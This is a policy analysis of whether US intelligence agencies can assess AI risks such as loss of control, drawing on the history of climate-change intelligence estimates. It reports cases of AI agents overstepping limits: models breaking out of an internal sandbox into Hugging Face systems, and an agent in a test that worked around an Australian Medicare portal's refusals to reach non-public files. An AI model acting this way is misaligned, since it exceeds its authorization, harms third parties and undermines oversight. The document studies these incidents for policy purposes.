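Access would help much less with other disputes. Retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write in the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that practitioners cannot agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. No company or foreign government has information that would settle this. An estimate could record the disagreement, but the survey has already done so at less cost. The case for a single judgement is therefore strongest on questions where someone has the answer but has not published it.

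### Likelihoods and recorded dissent

Officials' public remarks on AGI have not stated likelihoods or recorded dissents, as an intelligence estimate would. In July 2024 John Beieler, then ODNI's chief AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that nobody was close to producing AGI. Ellis's "still unclear" came a year later. The agencies may have become less confident that AGI was far away, or the two men may have chosen different words. Directive 203 would have required analysts to say whether their judgement had changed.

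They would also need a better question than when AGI will arrive. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* lists definitions that range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life, so two agencies could expect the same developments and still give different dates. The Federation of American Scientists suggests thresholds based on what a system can do, such as automating much of research and development or working alone for long periods. An analyst could estimate the chance that a Chinese laboratory will cross one of these within two years, and readers could later compare the estimate with what happened.

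Governments cannot prepare equally for everything, so they need some judgement of likelihood, though some people would rather not estimate it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota used five scenarios for 2030, ranging from an AI stall to superintelligent systems that nobody can control. They temporarily set aside which was most likely and asked participants what would follow if each one happened. This is a good way to prepare for events that analysts cannot assign a probability to, and it stops officials from dismissing a scenario because it sounds extreme. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota still made some judgement of likelihood, since they call a stall unlikely at current rates of progress.

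The American scale of probability terms is also too coarse for rare disasters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. Yet analysts who put the chance at 1 percent and at 5 percent could both call it "remote", a word that many readers would find reassuring. When assessing loss of control, analysts would need to give a figure or a narrower range and describe how bad the outcome could be.

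### A direct line and a duty to warn

Senior intelligence officials brief the President regularly, whereas a published report may not get his attention. The regularity of these briefings is a better reason to involve the agencies than access alone, because a briefer who returns every few days can correct last week's judgement, and has no AI product to sell. Access alone is a weak reason because others can reach him too. The science council exists to advise him, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that he negotiated a voluntary safety agreement with technology executives at the White House in September. IFP also wants CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

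Intelligence analysts also routinely warn of danger by choosing signs in advance, watching for them, and alerting officials when they appear. The Institute for Security and Technology has applied this method to loss of control, proposing seven indicators that include deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Its warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental failure of control with large-scale harm. The institute used public evidence, which weakens the claim that only intelligence agencies can provide warning.

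The scale is harder to apply than to design. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research settings or controlled tests. Level 4 includes measurable harm and three or more indicators in one case. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and began in an internal sandbox, which suggests Level 1, but they then broke into systems outside the company, which suggests Level 4. Somebody has to decide which level applies, and a think tank that does so has no authority to make officials respond.

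An intelligence agency would have more authority, but it would probably depend on American companies to report their own breaches. NDTV reports that the task force plans to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. CAISI could receive those warnings as easily as the CIA could, and CAISI's technical staff might understand them better.

The agencies are much harder to replace for dangers that begin abroad. IFP would make CAISI the government's centre of expertise on frontier AI, but it wants intelligence agencies to collect intelligence on Chinese developers and warn leaders when the developers' work poses an imminent risk. The Senate's bill would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but the committee's summaries describe no equivalent for Chinese AI.

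### Would an estimate be out of date?

AI may change faster than the agencies can agree on an assessment. If the NIC had finished an estimate on the control question in June 2026, the July breach would have forced it to reconsider within weeks. Bengio's team faced the same problem and published two shorter updates in late 2025, between its yearly reports.

But public work is not always quicker. The Federation of American Scientists published its findings about four months after its meeting. Cass-Beggs and da Mota held their workshop in March 2025 and published in 2026. The task force has 120 days from adopting its charter, until mid-February 2027, and the Vindman bill would give the DNI 180 days.

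How long an estimate stays current depends on its question. A ranking of the best models may last only a few months, but a judgement about which factories China depends on, or what its leaders want from AI, should last longer. The NIC can issue a shorter update when something important changes. Stating what would change the judgement, as the mock example did with chips and theft, helps readers notice when it is out of date.

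### Foreign intentions

The main public sources contain little about what foreign governments intend. System cards and evaluations are about models, and the international report is about the technology in general.

American officials need this information because they have competing accounts of China. Ellis told The Washington Times in 2025 that the United States and China were in a race to build, protect and govern AI. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting cautioned against treating the competition as a symmetric race to AGI. From public information, they thought China put more weight on spreading AI through industries such as manufacturing and healthcare, and that AGI mattered less to its strategy than to Silicon Valley's. They also saw signs that Chinese leaders were becoming more concerned about advanced systems. Several wanted American agencies to study these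 questions more closely, because little of China's internal debate is public.

An estimate could test both accounts and set out the evidence for each. It might still fail because, as Ellis admitted, the agencies had not historically monitored technological targets well enough, and because Chinese leaders may not have decided what they want. Participants at the meeting thought companies were driving the competition more than governments, in which case the plans of a few Chinese executives could matter as much as Beijing's. Even a low-confidence judgement would be useful if it showed officials that they were planning around an assumption.

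The Vindman bill is the one proposal that explicitly requests an NIE. It would have analysts examine the intended uses of Chinese AI systems, but not whether Beijing is trying to build AGI or how worried its leaders are about losing control of it.

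## Can agencies built to judge foreign states assess technology made by domestic firms?

American law lets intelligence analysts write about American AI models, but it stops their agencies from secretly gathering most of the evidence. An analyst studying a Chinese developer can ask the CIA for a source inside the firm or the NSA for its emails. For an American developer, the same analyst usually has to rely on what the company publishes or agrees to hand over.

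### What the law allows

*Executive Order 12333*, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and George W. Bush amended three times, sets the main rules for US intelligence agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations and people, or of international terrorists. The National Security Act of 1947, the basic statute for the agencies, now contains almost the same definition. Information about a Chinese laboratory clearly meets this definition, but information about an accident at a San Francisco laboratory does so only if there is some foreign connection.

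The order gives special protection to "United States persons", a term that covers companies incorporated in the country as well as citizens and permanent residents. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have this protection, as does the American subsidiary of a Chinese firm, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect, keep or pass on information about a US person only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. These procedures would affect an estimate that named OpenAI even if the analysts had collected nothing themselves, because they also cover passing information on.

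Under the U.S. Code's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency*, the CIA's director also has "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Congress used nearly the same words when it created the agency in 1947. President Gerald Ford later set up the Rockefeller Commission to investigate the CIA's activities inside the United States. In its 1975 *Legal Analysis*, the commission concluded that everything the agency does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence.

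Analysts can still learn a good deal under these rules. The order lets agencies collect public information, so an analyst can read system cards, research papers and court filings. Agencies may also collect information with the consent of the person concerned, so they can accept whatever a company volunteers.

Counterintelligence, which means detecting and countering foreign spies and saboteurs, is also allowed inside the United States. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer at an American laboratory, the FBI could investigate and share what it found. Other agencies may collect significant foreign intelligence inside the country when they cannot get it any other way, but not to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. They may place an officer in an American organization without telling its officials only under approved procedures and for an essential purpose.

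The FBI has another route, because the order does not restrict criminal investigations. Unauthorized access to a computer can be a crime, so the FBI might use warrants and subpoenas to investigate a company whose AI agent broke into someone's network, even without a foreign link. But a criminal investigator usually starts after the harm and asks whether somebody broke the law. The evidence would help with the control question but not answer it, because an analyst has to estimate how likely the next incident is.

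The Department of Homeland Security has an intelligence office, which collects information only openly or from public sources and passes warnings to companies and local governments. The office could compile public reports of AI incidents, but it could not force a company to disclose an incident.

A DNI who wanted an estimate on the control question could cite the order's broader term "national intelligence", which includes information gathered inside the United States on "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland security", provided that it concerns more than one agency. A serious AI accident would seem to qualify. A sceptical lawyer would answer that the definition covers only "intelligence", which under the order "includes foreign intelligence and counterintelligence". The order uses "means" in most of its other definitions, so "includes" may leave room for other kinds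 of intelligence. The published estimates on COVID-19 and climate change would also help the DNI's case. The DNI's argument seems strong enough to support analysis of information that the government already holds lawfully. It is much weaker as support for new collection from American companies, because the rules on US persons would still apply.

### Why the limits exist

When Congress created the CIA, some members feared it might become a secret police. Later inquiries found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans. The Rockefeller Commission described the CIA's interception of mail and Operation CHAOS, in which the agency looked for foreign influence on opponents of the Vietnam War and built up files on thousands of Americans. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Senator Frank Church in 1975 and 1976, found wider abuses. The FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King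 Jr., and for decades three American companies had given the NSA copies of international telegrams without warrants.

Both kinds of abuse could recur with AI. CHAOS began with a question about foreign influence, a legitimate subject for intelligence. An agency that asks today whether Chinese money supports American campaigns against data centres might end up with files on the campaigners. The telegram companies, which were private firms, cooperated with the government against their customers' interests. AI companies hold far more intimate material, since people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. Limits on spying on an AI company also protect its users.

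Most of these limits are easier to change than the ban on the CIA having internal security functions, because a president can rewrite an executive order alone, while Congress would have to amend a statute to lift the ban. Judges also see only part of this work. According to an NSA factsheet from June 2013, published by The Intercept (2014), the agency conducted most of its signals intelligence solely under Executive Order 12333. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires judicial oversight of spying on Americans, covered only a subset. A president who wanted more intelligence on American AI laboratories could loosen some of the rules quickly, and the public might not find out how the agencies used the change.

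### Judging one's own side

Even if companies volunteered all their information, analysts would have to get used to judging their own country. The 1990 predictions about the Gulf War showed that an estimate can mislead its readers if it leaves out American strengths. Judging whether China can match American models therefore requires a net assessment, which compares the two sides and considers how each would respond to the other. If American companies had much better models in their laboratories than on the market, comparing only released models would make China look closer to the United States than it was.

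The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment has compared military trends in the United States and other countries since 1973, often looking decades ahead. Andrew Marshall ran it until January 2015. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, its analysts foresaw China's military challenge several decades early, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that his memo also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in line with his priorities. The Pentagon's spokesman said the decision would focus resources on the most pressing challenges. Critics on the right had long complained about the office's spending. The Federalist's *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts To Famed Russia Collusion Hoaxer* (2025) concerned its payments to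 a man involved in the investigation of Donald Trump's links with Russia, which the outlet calls a hoax. CNAS argued that closing the office would deprive the Pentagon of independent and often contrarian analysis while saving very little money.

Hegseth restored the office later that year with a smaller budget, according to *Office of Net Assessment* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which cites a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025. The Pentagon had still requested money for the office's work about three months after Hegseth's order. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a page on one of the office's research budget lines, lists $2.9 million for 2025 and a request for nearly $3.5 million for 2026. The description of the planned work mentions biosciences and "information-related areas" but not AI.

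A stronger Office of Net Assessment would still have trouble with AI. Its staff could ask the US Navy, which belongs to the same department, for help comparing submarines, but to compare frontier models they would have to ask private companies, which might refuse. The office also studies military power, while much of the competition in AI is commercial. A team that included economists and people with access to the companies might do better, but it would still need the companies' consent.

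Analysts must judge American technology directly to answer the control question, though they do not need a comparison with China. The table lists what the agencies would need to answer each sample question.

| Question | Legal authority | Who holds the facts | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: Chinese developers catching up | Foreign intelligence for the Chinese half; public information and consent for the American half | Chinese developers and their chip suppliers; American companies for unreleased models | Chinese industry, chips, comparative testing, net assessment |
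| Theft: a foreign state taking US model weights | Foreign intelligence abroad; counterintelligence at home, led by the FBI | Foreign intelligence services, the FBI, the companies' security teams | Espionage, cybersecurity, how companies store and move weights |
| Control: a US-built model acting outside its authorization | Public information and consent; criminal investigation after a suspected offence; "national intelligence" is arguable | The company, government testers, and the victims of any incident | Machine learning, model evaluation, accident investigation |

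The agencies are best able to answer the theft question because they have the authority and the experience. They have the least authority on the control question, and would have to get most of the expertise from others.

### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows where the evidence about such an incident is held and how slowly it can reach a government. In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. An Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests. The agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models.

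The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared normal.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June and the official documents put it early on 19 June, a difference that time zones would explain. OpenAI found the incident later, during a review of billions of test and training runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the first access, and OpenAI knew of the breach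 for about the last 29 of those days. The company attributed this later delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The news then moved through the Australian government as follows.

| Who learned | Date in September | Days after the email |
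|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's cybersecurity team | 11 | 1 |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency | 15 | 5 |
| Senior advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher | 17 | 7 |
| The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 19 | 9 |

Spying on OpenAI's managers in July would have revealed nothing about this breach, because none of them seems to have known about it. The evidence was in the company's records of its agent's actions. Services Australia also had evidence in the portal's logs, which its staff later searched to check OpenAI's account of the breach. Closer monitoring of those logs might have caught the agent in June, and that is a job for network defenders.

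From 12 August, OpenAI knew about the behaviour and the Australian government did not. A legal duty to report could have shortened that period, but not the eight weeks before it, unless the law had also required the company to look for such behaviour sooner.

The government was responsible for the delay after 10 September. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in the portal, rated the incident "low" in impact and told ASD the same day, but it did not tell the AI Safety Institute. On 19 September someone in Gallagher's office asked whether it had, and suggested doing so early the next week "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on checking and fixing the problem.

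"Low" was a reasonable rating for a security team to give, because the agent had done little damage. An analyst working on the control question would have cared more that the agent worked around a refusal without being told to, which counts as a model acting outside its authorization, though it caused no serious harm. The institute, which works on AI safety, was among the last to hear of the incident.

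ASD also learned about the breach without spying on anyone, because Services Australia reported it. ASD then contacted OpenAI's local staff and helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. An American agency could likewise learn about a similar incident from a victim that chose to share the evidence.

The NSA also could not have used ASD, its Five Eyes partner, to get around American law. If ASD had passed it the details, the NSA would still have had to treat OpenAI as a US person and follow its procedures on what to keep and share. Executive Order 12333 also forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what the order prohibits, so the NSA could not have avoided those rules by asking ASD to spy on OpenAI.

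### Getting the evidence lawfully

One remedy is already American policy. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the DNI and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. Besides the exchanges and exercises described earlier, the partners may do joint research, protect data centres, and give AI companies the kind of technical help that defence contractors receive.

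Because companies consent to the partnerships, this is the easiest option under the rules on US persons. It suits the theft question well, since companies and agencies both want to keep foreign spies out. It would help less with the control question, because the partnerships are meant to secure the technology from attackers, and section 4(c) contains no request for companies to report what their own models have done. A company could accept the government's help against spies and say nothing about an incident like the one in Australia.

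Companies may also feel less free to refuse than "willing" suggests. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, thinks Congress should set the limits on surveillance, because the memorandum leaves open who has the authority to do so.

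The civil-liberties objection is that the company consents, but its staff and users may suffer the harm. Employees cannot easily refuse vetting when their employer accepts government help with it, and many AI researchers are not American citizens. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the memorandum for referring to the civil liberties of "American citizens", although the protections also cover other US persons, such as permanent residents. EPIC was writing about how agencies use AI, but its point matters for partnerships too. The memorandum does not repeal Executive Order 12333, so permanent residents keep their protection under it. Foreign researchers on temporary visas generally have less protection.

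Mandatory incident reporting would help more with the control question. If a company's model got into someone else's systems or escaped a test environment, the company would have to tell the government within a fixed time. The attack on Hugging Face showed that state laws in California and New York can fail to cover such an incident. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

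On 16 September OpenAI released a voluntary framework for publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of them about the Medicare portal. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting third parties go on OpenAI's "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. A company may have good reasons to wait, such as letting the victim fix a weakness before criminals hear of it, but under a voluntary scheme the company decides how long to wait.

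A reporting law would raise privacy problems when an incident involved customers, because a report might contain their names and conversations. If the government passed those reports to intelligence agencies, the agencies would receive material on Americans that they could not have collected themselves. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring companies to remove personal details before sending reports to a civilian body, and by forbidding the government to use the reports for unrelated investigations. The Medicare case would have raised few such concerns, because the agent was working on an internal test.

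Companies might also write less candid reports if they feared prosecution. The Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence, which is reasonable after a breach but gives the next company a reason to seek legal advice before consulting its engineers. Aviation regulators face a similar problem, and some offer limited protection to people who report mistakes promptly. Still, reporting to a civilian body seems the best of these remedies for the control question, since it would produce facts about incidents without giving intelligence agencies a new domestic role.

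Congress could go further and give an intelligence agency a new domestic mandate to collect information from AI companies. The FBI would be the most likely choice, because the CIA would need an exception to a rule in place since 1947. The argument for a mandate is that partnerships and reporting laws don't work well if a company lies to conceal a dangerous model, while an agency with the power to inspect records could check the company's claims.

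That power would also let the agency see the company's research, its staff's messages and perhaps its users' conversations, and the agency might do much of the work in secret. Operation CHAOS is a reason to expect such a mandate to grow. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees a gap between NSPM-11's language about accountability and what people believe this administration will do. A secret domestic power would widen that gap. A civilian inspector with a published mandate, whose decisions could be appealed in court, could check a company's records with less danger to everyone else.

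Intelligence analysts could still use what a civilian body learned. Executive Order 12333 lets the DNI send "advisory tasking" to departments outside the intelligence community, under procedures that the Attorney General approves. The DNI could ask the Department of Commerce, where CAISI tests models, for information on AI incidents. Commerce could refuse, and it could share only what AI companies had told it.

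## What does the record of intelligence assessments of climate change show?

American intelligence agencies have worked on climate change, on and off, since 1992. No foreign government planned climate change, so it resembles the question of AI control more than the agencies' usual subjects do. Analysts took the physical science from scientists and assessed only how climate change would affect states and American security. This method led to a public National Intelligence Estimate in 2021, but by March 2025 the Annual Threat Assessment no longer covered climate change.

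### Opening the satellite archive

In 1990 Al Gore, then a senator, asked the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, to consider releasing environmental information from their secret archives. The Cold War was ending, and Robert Gates, the CIA's director, was looking for new work for his agency. In October 1992 the CIA sponsored a task force, later renamed MEDEA, and about 70 environmental scientists received high-level security clearances to study the archived images. *The MEDEA Program* is an insider account by Baker, who co-chaired the task force, and Zall, the CIA officer who reviewed the archives.

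President Bill Clinton released more than 800,000 early satellite images in 1995 on the scientists' advice. The images extended the civilian satellite record, which began in 1972, back to 1960, which let anyone compare the Aral Sea in 1962 with what remained of it in 1994. Pictures of missile sites were of little use to oceanographers, so the agencies also agreed to take about 1,800 new images of subjects such as sea ice, glaciers and forests.

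The Christian Science Monitor's *Post-Cold-War Partners* reported that some intelligence officials worried the scientists' access would interfere with spying, and that some scientists doubted the data would be useful. The scientists' doubts now look mistaken. In 2009 the Polar Research Board, part of the National Academy of Sciences, stressed the scientific value of the sea ice images, and its opinion is more independent than that of MEDEA's founders.

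The programme ended in 2001, restarted in 2008 with help from Senator Dianne Feinstein, and ended again in 2015. During the first gap, the satellites kept photographing Arctic sea ice for eight years because nobody had cancelled the instruction, and the scientists returned to find thousands of new pictures.

MEDEA's members mostly worked out what secret images could add to earth science. They did not write intelligence assessments of how a warmer climate would affect governments.

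### The 2008 assessment

In spring 2007 House Democrats put a clause in the annual intelligence bill requiring a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, led a Republican attempt to remove it, arguing that it would divert resources from fighting terrorism. The House voted to keep the clause, but President George W. Bush vetoed the final bill in 2008 over an unrelated provision on interrogation.

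The agencies wrote an assessment anyway. Grist's *Muckraker* described it as something Congress had requested, but that was only part of the reason for it. Thomas Fingar, then chairman of the National Intelligence Council, told two House committees that the agencies began the work after a 2006 review of the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, and raised it to a more formal level after seeing draft language in Congress (Fingar 2008, *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*).

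He told them that the intelligence community does not do climate research, so his analysts had first looked for people in government who did. They took their baseline from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, mostly using one of its mid-range projections. They did not evaluate the science or judge how much the climate would change. They added country data on water shortages and on people living near rising seas, and worked with the Naval Postgraduate School to judge how well particular states could cope.

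The US National Intelligence Council's main judgement in its 2008 assessment was that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail by 2030, but that it would worsen existing problems such as poverty and weak institutions. The Council also thought that government policies to deal with climate change might affect American security even more than the physical changes.

Fingar acknowledged that open data would be enough for much, if not all, of the next round of analysis, on storms and crops, and that universities could do much of the basic work. Yet the agencies classified the assessment, and the National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, was still asking ODNI to release it 17 years later. One plausible reason for the secrecy is that analysts had rated how well named countries, some of them friendly, could cope with climate change.

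### The CIA's centre and a blocked statement

In September 2009 the CIA announced a Center on Climate Change and National Security, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' article *CIA Forms Semi-Secret Unit on Climate and Security* (2011). Almost nothing else about the centre became public. When the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson requested its studies on the effects of global warming, the CIA refused to release any part of them. A writer for the Federation of American Scientists accepted that secret sources might justify withholding some of the material, but objected that the CIA was treating everything the centre did as secret.

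SEJ's *Terrified CIA Urged To Shed Secrecy About Climate Threats* (2011) describes the complaint that the centre's secrecy made its work useless to the rest of the government, the public and researchers. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, also disliked the secrecy, but its larger objection was that the CIA should not be working on global warming at all. The CIA closed the centre in 2012, while Barack Obama, who wanted action on climate change, was president. Because the centre's studies were secret, few people outside the government could judge what the country had lost.

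In June 2019, Rod Schoonover, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, testified to the House Intelligence Committee on climate and security. According to press reports at the time, White House officials had objected to the scientific part of his written statement, which relied on federal science agencies such as NASA, and the bureau had refused to cut it. The committee did not receive the statement for the record because the White House had not approved it. Schoonover resigned soon afterwards.

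Officials attacked the science that Schoonover had taken from others, even though relying on outside science is supposed to keep analysts out of scientific disputes.

### Two judgements from the 2021 estimate

President Joe Biden ordered an intelligence estimate on climate change soon after taking office. The National Intelligence Council wrote *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021), which ODNI (2021) published that October and called the first National Intelligence Estimate on the subject.

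Its analysts again relied on the IPCC and on federal science agencies, whose staff reviewed the scientific content. An Energy Department scientist wrote an annex on how climate models work. The analysts also said they had set aside the views of a small minority of scientists, ranging from those who think climate change does not exist to those who see it as a near-term threat to human existence.

One of the three key judgements was that international tensions "are likely to grow" (a 55 to 80 percent chance) as countries disagree about how to cut emissions faster. Analysts expected governments to argue over who should act and who should pay, and to compete for the minerals and technologies that clean energy requires.

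Another key judgement was that the physical effects of climate change are "likely to exacerbate" cross-border disputes. Analysts wrote that shrinking sea ice was already increasing competition in the Arctic, and warned that clashes over water and migration were becoming more likely, especially after 2030. They also saw "an increasing chance" that some country would try to cool the planet on its own by reflecting sunlight back into space, though that phrase doesn't indicate how likely this was.

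The analysts gave confidence levels by topic instead of attaching one to each judgement.

| What they had to know | Who supplied it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperatures over the next two decades | Federal scientists | High |
| Regional extremes of weather and other effects | Federal scientists | Moderate |
| How fast countries will give up fossil fuels | Intelligence analysts, using outside energy data | Moderate, and lower after 2030 |
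| How climate effects will reach US security interests, and when and where tensions will arise | Intelligence analysts | Low to moderate |

The agencies were most confident in the science they took from others and least confident about how states would behave, which is their own subject. The analysts attributed this low confidence to the complexity of human decisions and the difficulty of connecting models of climate, weather and society. The judgement on border disputes depends on every row of the table except perhaps the one on fossil fuels, so it warrants low to moderate confidence at most. The assessment gives no confidence level for this key judgement, so readers have to work it out.

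The published estimate contains no dissent. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases climate change national intelligence estimate* described the findings as the consensus of all 18 members of the intelligence community. The intelligence historian Calder Walton went further in the Harvard Gazette's *How climate change will impact national security* (2021), saying, "There are no naysayers; there's no doubt." He was right that the agreement was significant, but the agencies had plenty of doubt, and rated their own main contribution to the estimate as low to moderate confidence.

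An annex to the estimate lists four developments that would change the assessment, such as a breakthrough in clean energy or military action that pushed Arctic diplomacy aside. Analysts were right about this risk to diplomacy, but they had mainly worried about a non-Arctic country, especially China, starting large military operations in the region. Five months after ODNI published the estimate, the other members of the Arctic Council suspended their work with Russia because it had invaded Ukraine.

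The 2021 estimate also excluded effects on the American homeland and on military bases. The National Intelligence Council's *Implications for US National Security of Anticipated Climate Change* (2016) had likewise excluded the homeland. Fingar had discussed both in 2008, and mentioned about two dozen nuclear facilities on American coasts. Just Security's *Getting climate intelligence right* criticised the 2021 estimate for leaving its warning of "massive" impacts until the last paragraph of the discussion, where officials could easily miss it.

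### Off the threat list

Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment to senators that March. *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate Change* (Sikorsky, 2025) points out that even a passage on Russia and the Arctic did not mention the melting ice. Erin Sikorsky is a former intelligence officer who directs the Center for Climate and Security, which campaigns for attention to climate change.

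Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) reports that Senator Angus King asked Gabbard whether climate change had been solved and who had decided to leave it off the list. Gabbard replied that she had focused on the most critical and direct threats and had not told the agencies to avoid the subject.

Climate change is missing from the 2026 edition too. ODNI included one line on extreme weather, saying it is likely to keep driving migration indirectly by making low-income countries poorer and hungrier. Analysts wrote that Arctic shipping lanes are becoming "more accessible" without saying why. In 2021 the same council attributed this to shrinking sea ice.

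An innocent explanation is that the Annual Threat Assessment mainly covers the coming year, and in the 2026 foreword the agencies warn against treating every problem in the world as a direct threat to the United States. But the analysts also projected missile threats to 2035 and discussed a code-breaking quantum computer that no country has built.

Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, sees political interference in the omission. She notes that in 2019, during Trump's first term, the agencies still warned that climate change would probably fuel competition for resources and social discontent. In 2025 Gabbard gutted the National Intelligence Council office that covered climate, saying it had pursued a political agenda that ran counter to the President's priorities. Gabbard's action is better evidence of interference than the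 omission, because she gave a political reason for it. If analysts had seen what happened to that office, she would not have needed to tell them to leave climate out.

### What difference did it make?

The assessment's effect on defence planning is hard to isolate. The Pentagon's 2010 strategy statement, the Quadrennial Defense Review, said that climate change does not cause conflict alone but can speed up instability, which is very close to Fingar's judgement. But Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to consider climate in the review, and a group of retired generals and admirals had called climate change a "threat multiplier" in 2007. The assessment probably gave official backing to a view that planners were already adopting. The National Security Archive thinks that view also did harm, because it "straightjacketed" environmental intelligence for more than 20 years.

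The most obvious public benefit came from MEDEA's images, which scientists could use for purposes the CIA had never considered. The 2021 estimate was more modestly useful, since its science was already available, but it showed readers which 11 countries the agencies considered most vulnerable and what might change the agencies' minds. The public got much less from the 2008 assessment, because only cleared readers could examine its judgements in full. Still, Anna Eshoo, who chaired one of the committees at the hearing on the assessment, called the hearing the first time the US government had acknowledged the security implications of climate change (Eshoo (2008), in *Opening Statement of Chairwoman Anna G. Eshoo*).

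Hoekstra and Judicial Watch accused the agencies of mission creep. The cost of the 2008 assessment seems to give that charge little support, since a few offices wrote it from open sources with help from outside scientists. Satellites are more expensive, and the forgotten order to photograph sea ice suggests that side projects can continue after their sponsors are gone. The Cipher Brief reported the opposite complaint under Biden. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy and a main user of this intelligence, wanted significantly more of it, and the agencies seemed unsure of their role.

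Climate work also depended heavily on who was in office, though party explains only some of the changes. Analysts finished the 2008 assessment under Bush, a Republican, and the CIA closed its climate centre and ended MEDEA for the second time under Obama, a Democrat. MEDEA owed its start to Gore and Gates and its revival to Feinstein. Interest from a few powerful people mattered more than any lasting rule. Congress requires an Annual Threat Assessment, but the DNI may leave out any subject they consider less urgent.

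Other governments have taken up some of the work. Sikorsky notes that Germany published an intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024 and Britain released a report on nature and security in 2026, while Australia has kept its assessment secret.

### The other case: infectious disease

The NIC had used a similar method on infectious disease. In January 2000 it published an estimate of the global threat over the next 20 years, based largely on public health data. Analysts judged that disease would endanger Americans at home and U.S. soldiers abroad and would add to instability in poor countries. They set out three scenarios and thought the most likely was that the threat would worsen for about a decade, followed by limited improvement.

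The agencies also faced a harder question about disease, the origin of COVID-19, on which the science was unsettled and China held much of the evidence. In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of their views. Four agencies and the NIC believed, with low confidence, that the first human infection came from an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it came from a laboratory incident, and others could not choose between the two explanations. The agencies wrote that they would probably need China's cooperation to reach a firm conclusion.

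The summary was still useful, because it showed officials how weak the evidence was on both sides. But drawing on scientists' work could not settle the question, because the scientists also disagreed and were missing the same Chinese records. An assessment of an accident in a Chinese AI laboratory might be useful and limited in much the same way.

### What would carry over to AI

Intelligence analysts have written about rising seas and malaria without claiming to be oceanographers or doctors, which answers one objection to an AI estimate, that they should write only about enemies. Like the 2021 climate estimate, an AI estimate could name the outside experts it relied on and the views it set aside, and state which events would change its conclusions.

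Analysts could also study how governments react to AI risk. Both climate assessments treated the response to climate change as a separate source of trouble. According to the National Security Archive's *The Climate Security Threat* (2026), State Department analysts predicted in 2021 that climate action by European governments would widen political divisions there and warned about the rise of populist parties. For AI, analysts might ask whether Beijing would disclose or hide an accident in which a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model. They can study that question without first deciding how likely the accident is.

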